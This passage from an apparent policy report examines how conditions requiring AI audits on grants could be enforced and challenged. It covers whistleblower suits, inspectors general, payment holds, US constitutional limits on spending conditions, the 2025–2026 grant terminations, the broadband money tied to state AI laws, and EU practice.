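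These cases have continued even though the Defense Department paused the outside-assessment part of its certification scheme in summer 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). Very few defendants have fought in court, as Arnold & Porter notes, so judges have had little chance to decide whether cybersecurity terms pass the Supreme Court's materiality test. Cybersecurity cases also brought in only $52 million of the $6.8 billion that the government recovered under the Act in the 2025 fiscal year, when insiders filed a record 1,297 suits, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement*.

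An insider suit costs the funder little because the insider's lawyers do much of the early work and are usually paid from the winnings or by the defendant. The burden falls on the Justice Department, on insiders who may wait years for an outcome, and on recipients that must defend themselves against weak cases.

### Who can stop an insider's suit

Opponents of insider suits argue that the Constitution gives the president, not private citizens, the power to enforce federal law. A federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024, ruling that insiders act as federal officers without being properly appointed. On 1 September 2026 an appeals court unanimously reversed that ruling, because an insider's role is temporary, personal and limited to one case. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Holds That Qui Tam Provisions Of The False Claims Act* reports that four other appeals courts have also rejected challenges to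 the suits.

The court sent the defendants' remaining arguments about presidential power back to the Florida judge. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that challenges are pending in two other appeals courts, and three Supreme Court justices have voiced doubts about suits by insiders. For now, insiders can sue anywhere in the country. If the Supreme Court ruled against such suits, the government could still bring its own cases, but it would lose its main source of tips.

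The government can already end a whistleblower's suit it opposes. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported concerns about the trial to the FDA and lost her job the same day. The government declined to join her suit, then later intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims were weak, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). It also rejected her retaliation claim, since the trial judge had found that she had not adequately alleged that she was trying to stop fraud against the government or that her employer knew she was.

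An insider with evidence of a missing AI audit can thus bypass an inattentive grant office, but not a government that has decided against enforcing the condition. An employee who complains that a model is unsafe, but does not mention a false statement to the funder, may have no protection under the Act.

### Inspectors general and legislative auditors

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates the agency and the people it pays, and who can demand documents and refer fraud to prosecutors. GAO and state auditors do similar work for legislatures or the public. These offices can find both missing and bad audits. New York's comptroller, for example, identified at least 17 possible violations where the city's department had found one. An inspector general could also commission a back-check from a specialist.

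Enforcement by comptrollers and inspectors general takes staff time and often comes late. The comptroller's findings appeared almost two and a half years after New York began enforcing its law, and NIH's inspector general examined 72 trials after their results were already due. Few such offices have people who can judge tests of an AI model. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Congress give investigative authority to agencies with expertise in auditing AI, following the example of a Justice Department strike force that pursues bid-rigging across government.

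Watchdogs such as inspectors general usually recommend action and leave the agency to decide whether to stop paying. They also depend on politicians. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

### Suits by the people the condition protects

Someone harmed by an unaudited system might want to enforce the condition directly. In the invented city of Harwick, a benefit applicant whose payment was delayed by the software could ask a court to order the city to get the audit. Section 1983, a federal civil-rights law from 1871, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their federal rights, but the Supreme Court has made it hard to use the law to enforce funding conditions.

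In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, decided in June 2025, a patient challenged South Carolina's decision to exclude Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid programme. Federal law says that Medicaid patients may obtain care from any qualified provider, but the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this provision did not give patients a right they could enforce. Individuals can sue to enforce a condition on federal money only if the law clearly gives them a right, and few such laws do. The usual remedy is for the federal government to withhold the money, so enforcement again depends on the agency that failed to act.

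Congress could write an audit law that names the people it protects and gives them rights. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed a nursing-home resident's family to sue under Section 1983 because the federal nursing-home law expressly referred to residents' rights. A condition that an agency wrote into a grant without such a statute would have little chance of supporting a suit. Section 1983 can also rarely be used against private companies.

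Affected people could also sue under contract law if the grant agreement says they may enforce the audit term. Without such a clause, their suit would probably fail, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that clinics could not sue drug companies over pricing agreements the companies had signed with the government. A private foundation could include this clause as easily as a ministry could.

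Applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, so even with a right to sue, they are poor at detecting missing audits. If they do sue, their lawyers may obtain internal documents that reveal a bad audit. But litigation is expensive for everyone, and a small recipient might refuse a grant that exposed it to lawsuits. For audits of catastrophic risk, there may be no injury to sue over until the catastrophe happens.

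### Registers that outsiders can read

A funder could publish a register of every award that requires an audit, with the due date, the date the report arrived and a link to it. The due date is essential because it lets readers see which reports are overdue. The New York researchers could count the audits employers had posted, but not how many were required. The register would take little work because the funder already has a list of its awards, although somebody must decide which of them need an audit.

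Publicity alone may not produce the missing reports. Since 2018 the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website run by University of Oxford researchers, has named trials that appear overdue in reporting results under US law and calculated the fines the FDA could impose. Yet almost 30% of trials were still without results in 2026, according to the FDA's own figures. Outsiders also cannot use a register to detect a bad audit unless it includes enough of the report for them to examine, as Gerchick and colleagues did with New York's audit reports.

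A public register can weaken an insider's case. Daniel Kirk, a veteran who had worked for Schindler Elevator, suspected that the company had broken a rule requiring federal contractors to report on their employment of veterans. Freedom-of-information requests to the Labor Department revealed that Schindler had filed no reports in five separate years, according to Quimbee's *Schindler Elevator Corporation v. United States ex rel. Daniel Kirk*. Kirk sued Schindler over its claims that it had complied. But the False Claims Act restricts suits based on information that is already public. The Supreme Court held that the department's written reply counted as a public report, according to Justia's *Schindler Elevator Corp. v. United States ex rel. Kirk* (2011).

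If a federal register listed missing AI audits, a court could dismiss a False Claims Act suit by an outsider who had only compared the register with a list of payments. Under the Act's current text, the government can oppose dismissal, and an insider can still sue with independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public. An employee who saw a manager sign a false statement would probably qualify. The register is still worth having because withholding a payment can deal with most missing audits without a lawsuit.

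### Holds that need no official decision

An automatic payment hold doesn't depend on an official noticing a missing audit, as long as staff have marked the award as needing one. The auditor could file the report through its own account to stop recipients from uploading a forgery. The system could also check that the auditor is on the approved list and that the report identifies the model version it covers.

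A hold like this catches every missing report on a marked award, but it cannot detect sham audits, and it misses awards that staff failed to mark. GAO got a fake ethics board onto a federal register, so someone must also vet the auditors on the list. The funder pays once to change its software and then pays staff to correct mistakes, while recipients bear the cost of payments held in error. A weak agency may never install the hold, but a legislature can require it. Many US agencies already pay grants through a system run by the health department, so a single change there could cover several funders.

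The hold on payments would also help insiders who sue, because a record of refused payments is evidence that the audit matters to the government. Signed exceptions would hurt their cases if officials granted them freely. An exception should therefore give a reason and a new deadline, and release only enough money to keep the project running until the auditor reports.

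## What legal limits and political risks do funding conditions carry?

An automatic payment hold works without an official's decision, but a recipient can still challenge the underlying condition in court. US courts rarely strike down a condition that Congress has written clearly into law, but one that an agency or president adds on their own authority is more likely to be struck down. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) sets out four constitutional limits on federal conditions, and an audit of a funded AI system could satisfy all of them. The political risk is harder to limit, because whoever holds office can use the same power for other ends. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration used it to end research grants and to discourage states from regulating AI.

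The four limits apply to federal money. A private foundation can attach almost any lawful term to its grants. A state must respect free speech but isn't bound by the limits specific to Congress's spending power.

### The four constitutional tests

A recipient must be able to tell what it is agreeing to. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared a grant to a contract. Congress had given states money for services to people with developmental disabilities, and had declared in the law's findings that these people had a right to "appropriate treatment" in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that the findings only stated a policy, so states had not promised such treatment by taking the money.

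An AI grant law that merely praised independent audits in its preamble would fail in the same way. A term requiring a new audit after any "substantial" change to a model might also be too vague. Between 2022 and 2024, three federal appeals courts ruled against a term in a pandemic relief law that barred states from using the money to "indirectly offset" lost tax revenue. Congress had given no baseline for measuring the loss. The judges disagreed about whether an agency's regulations can ever fill such a gap, so the safest law would specify in its own text which systems need an audit and what a recipient could lose.

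The need for consent also limits whom the government can penalise. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections* (2026), a prisoner sought damages from two prison officials under a law tied to federal funding. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the state had accepted the money and its terms, but the officials had not. By the same logic, a grant to a university could not make the head of a laboratory personally liable for a missing audit unless he or she had separately agreed. A software supplier outside the grant has not agreed to its terms either, which is another reason to require the recipient to get the supplier's written consent to an audit.

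A condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, reasoning that differing drinking ages made interstate travel less safe. The Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated. An audit of software bought with a grant would easily meet this requirement, because it checks whether the grant bought a working system. An agency that threatened all of a university's grants over one unaudited model would have more trouble meeting it, because lower courts have objected to conditions that put separate funding at risk.

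Congress may attach conditions to the money it offers states, but states must have a real choice to refuse. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that Congress had gone too far by threatening to withhold all Medicaid money from states that did not expand the programme. That money made up more than 10% of most states' revenue, whereas the highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget. No other condition has failed this test in the Supreme Court, and an ordinary AI grant would be far too small to coerce a state. Companies and private universities may be unable to argue coercion, because the limit exists to protect states. When private care homes challenged conditions on Medicare and Medicaid money, a federal judge said they had chosen to depend on it.

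Finally, a condition must not violate another constitutional right, such as free speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a term that required groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Because a group could not adopt that view for the funded project alone, the term also controlled what it said with its own money. An audit condition requires access and facts, not a statement of belief. The funder can preserve that difference by having the auditor write the report and leaving the recipient free to dispute it. A term that made a laboratory declare opposition to publishing model weights would be much closer to the one the Court rejected.

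### Auditing the funded system or everything the recipient builds

Suppose an agency gives a company $5 million to build a diagnostic model for hospitals, and the company also sells a chatbot built with private money. A narrow funding condition would require an audit of only the hospital model, while a broad one would also cover the chatbot. A safety argument for the broad condition is that the chatbot may be the more dangerous system.

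Broad funding conditions can be lawful. Universities that take federal money must give military recruiters the same access as other employers, and the Supreme Court upheld this requirement in 2006 because Congress could have imposed it without offering money. Congress could probably use its power over interstate commerce to require audits of AI developers, so a company-wide audit condition written by Congress would have a good chance in court. An agency that added such a condition on its own would have to explain how an audit of a company's chatbot, for example, relates to a hospital grant.

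Compulsory publication is riskier when it covers privately funded products. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the law forced them to speak about contested subjects. A company could make a similar objection if it had to publish its own opinion of its chatbot's dangers. Including privately funded products would also make the audits cost more. Auditing ten products at $200,000 each would take $2 million, or 40% of the grant, not counting the cost of any repairs.

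The federal broadband programme already imposes a broad condition. States must agree not to enforce their price controls or net neutrality rules (which stop internet providers from favouring some websites) against companies in the programme. According to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026), the condition applies wherever a company operates in the state, including on lines that received no federal money.

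### Can an agency act without Congress?

The Constitution gives Congress the power over federal spending, so an agency needs a law that allows it to impose a condition, and general wording in that law may not be enough. In 2017 and 2018 the Justice Department required states and cities to certify compliance with a law on sharing immigration information in order to receive certain police grants. The grant statute required recipients to obey "all other applicable Federal laws". Three appeals courts read this to mean laws about the grants, and held that the department had exceeded its authority. A fourth read it to include laws that apply to the recipients, and sided with the department. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement, because the department dropped the conditions and the parties ended the case.

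An agency that relied on similar wording to require AI audits would face the same dispute, and its case would be harder to make because no federal law yet requires such audits. Its case would be stronger if Congress had told it to set conditions on the subject. Medicare law, for example, lets the health department set requirements to protect patients' health and safety. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on that power when it allowed the department to require hospital staff to be vaccinated. The department could argue that audits of diagnostic AI protect patients too.

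Agencies also have more freedom with grants they award by competition than with grants that Congress divides by formula, as it did with the police money. Bateyko and Levy note that an agency can require winners of competitive grants to accept monitoring and pass key reviews.

Such terms are easiest to set before the award, as the housing department learned from its security-camera grants. An applicant can budget for the cost or decide not to apply, but a recipient two years into a project has hired staff and cannot easily give the money back. The lead opinion in *NFIB* objected to surprising states with conditions after they had joined a programme. An agency that wants an audit during an existing award can ask the recipient to accept an amendment, or wait until the next award. It can also plan for audits in the original award, for instance with a term that requires one if the project trains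 a model above a stated size.

### The grant terminations of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration terminated or froze thousands of research grants, mostly for reasons unrelated to any breach by the recipient. Agencies often relied on a clause in the general grant rules about awards that no longer serve their priorities. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revise those rules so that agencies could end any discretionary grant for their own convenience. He also told agencies to have political appointees review new awards. Under such terms, a laboratory could lose its grant even if it passed every audit.

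Another new funding condition, on diversity programmes, uses the same legal device as the order on dangerous biological research. Since January 2025, agencies have been instructed to make recipients certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes and agree that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act. A judge in Maryland blocked the condition in February 2025, but an appeals court suspended the block in March and set it aside in February 2026.

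The Supreme Court has made it harder to get terminated grants back. In *Department of Education v. California*, in April 2025, it held that a district court probably could not order the government to resume payments, because claims for money under a contract belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* that August, four justices would have let the district court's orders stand in full and four would have suspended all of them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's deciding vote split the case, so a recipient must seek its money in the claims court but can challenge the policy behind a termination in a district court.

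Both rulings were provisional, and the Congressional Research Service finds that lower courts are still unsure how broadly the rulings apply. One appeals court has since upheld the parts of an order that protected future funding but struck out the parts that made an agency pay grants it had already awarded. A university that lost a grant over an alleged sham audit might therefore need one lawsuit to recover the money and another to challenge the audit rule. The claims court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project, and the researchers may have left by the time it rules.

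A funder of AI could abuse an audit condition by insisting on approving the auditor and choosing a subject unrelated to most of the funded work. The Trump administration made a similar demand of Harvard in April 2025, when it told the university to hire an outside party, acceptable to the government, to audit its students and staff for "viewpoint diversity". Harvard rejected this and other demands, and the administration froze more than $2 billion in grants. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze violated the First Amendment and the procedures in civil-rights law, and the administration appealed in December.

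### Broadband money and state AI laws

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), used federal funding to discourage state AI regulation. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to issue a notice making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for the broadband money left after they have paid for new connections. The order also told all agencies to consider withholding other discretionary grants from states that pass conflicting AI laws, unless those states sign a binding promise not to enforce them. It directed Commerce to look in particular for laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. Officials could try to apply that description to Illinois's audit law, which requires developers to publish their reports.

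The notice was due on 11 March 2026, but the Commerce Department office responsible for it said it needed more time. The office's chief of staff said the restriction would affect only "a handful of states", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). Senior House Democrats called any such restriction an unlawful refusal to spend money that Congress had appropriated. By late September the office had still not issued the notice, and up to $21 billion was on hold pending guidance, as Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports. Officials also had not decided what states could spend the money on, so the AI condition accounts for only part of the delay. By late November Nebraska had received about $57 million of its $405 million, according to Bamer's *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*.

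The threat influenced legislators even without a notice. Missouri lawmakers hesitated over a bill on liability for harm caused by AI because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Louisiana representatives dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills. But the order did not stop state regulation. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, and Illinois and California then passed their laws on audits and auditors.

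Courts have had no final notice to review, but the condition looks vulnerable to legal challenge. Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the programme in 2021, so the states' best argument is probably that Congress never authorised the condition. The president told Commerce to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband networks, presumably to show that the condition relates to the programme's purpose. Coercion would be harder to prove because $900 million is a little under 2% of Missouri's roughly $50 billion annual budget, which is well above the share in *Dole* but far below the share in *NFIB*.

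California's case shows how hard it is to refuse money when the terms change late. The state had spent years preparing to receive $1.4 billion to connect more than 270,000 people to broadband when the administration added the term on net neutrality. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who helped to pass California's net neutrality law, urged the state to challenge the terms in court before accepting the money (Jefferson Public Radio, *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*, 2026). The state instead took the money and said it would stand behind its law (Johnson, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, 2026). The federal agency did not change its position (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). If the dispute reaches court, California will have to explain why it accepted terms it did not intend to follow.

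Congress could decide directly whether states may require audits. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lori Trahan's November revision would allow stricter state laws.

### A voluntary bargain or an offer nobody can refuse?

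Supporters of funding conditions argue that nobody has a right to a grant. Taxpayers provide the money, their representatives decide what it should achieve, and applicants who dislike the terms can decline the grant. If courts protected recipients from every unwelcome term, they would take decisions about the money's purpose away from the legislature. Supporters also argue that a condition is milder than a law because it binds only those who accept it.

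Critics reply that many recipients cannot afford to refuse. *Conditional Spending*, a law journal article, describes how the federal government can tax a state's residents and then offer the revenue back on terms it could not have imposed by law. If the state refuses, its residents still pay the tax. A university laboratory may have only one realistic source of funding in its field, so refusing the grant would mean giving up the research.

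The argument that laboratories consent to funding conditions is convincing when the terms are public before anyone applies and other funders exist. It is much weaker when a laboratory has only one possible funder, and *NFIB* probably does not protect private laboratories. Even fair terms allow favouritism if officials have wide discretion over which projects need an audit, how serious a fault is and who gets an exception. An official could use that discretion to punish a critic of the government without mentioning the criticism.

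### Safeguards against misuse

Congress wrote strong safeguards into Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. Before cutting off funds, an agency must seek voluntary compliance, offer a hearing and make an express finding of a violation on the record. It must also send Congress a written report and wait 30 days. The cut-off may affect only the programme, or part of it, where the agency found the violation. The judge in Harvard's case relied partly on the administration's failure to follow these steps.

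An AI audit law could adapt this procedure. If Congress specified which systems need an audit, it would settle the question of authority, give applicants notice and leave officials less room to pick targets. The agency would have to identify the missing report or the fault in the audit in a written finding, so a court could see whether the agency was using the audit as a pretext. A quick outside appeal, like the one in the draft condition for Harwick, could spare recipients a claims court case that may take years.

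If a university has $300 million in federal grants and one $5 million project has no audit, a penalty limited to that project puts less than 2% of the grant money at risk. Threatening the whole $300 million would get the university's attention sooner, as the suspensions of human research around 2000 did, but it would also give an administration with other motives for pressuring the university 60 times as much leverage.

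Every safeguard also slows enforcement, and funders already hesitate to withhold money. Agencies should therefore reserve the full procedure for accusations of sham audits. When a report is simply missing, an agency should only have to send a short notice and allow the recipient to correct clerical errors before it holds payment. Agencies should publish the signed exceptions to these holds so that outsiders can check whether politically connected recipients get more of them. These safeguards won't stop an administration that ignores the law, but they give the recipient a better case when it sues.

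### The European Union

EU research grants have some of the same limits. The funder's powers come from legislation, and its standard grant agreement sets out the penalties in advance. Before it reduces or ends a grant for a breach, it must generally give the recipient its reasons and 30 days to reply. A reduction must be proportionate to the breach, which US constitutional law does not require of ordinary grant penalties. An ethics review can already add outside checks to a project, so an AI audit would fit into the existing agreement.

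The ban on coercing states with money and the split between two kinds of federal court are features of US law. The EU openly uses its budget to influence governments. A 2020 regulation allows it to withhold money from a member state whose breaches of the rule of law affect, or seriously risk affecting, the EU's finances in a sufficiently direct way. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the regulation in February 2022, noting that any measure must be proportionate.

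That December, EU governments suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary. They also barred new EU grants to the public-interest trusts that ran more than 20 Hungarian universities, partly because politicians sat on the trusts' boards. Researchers at those universities lost access to new grants, although they had not appointed the politicians.
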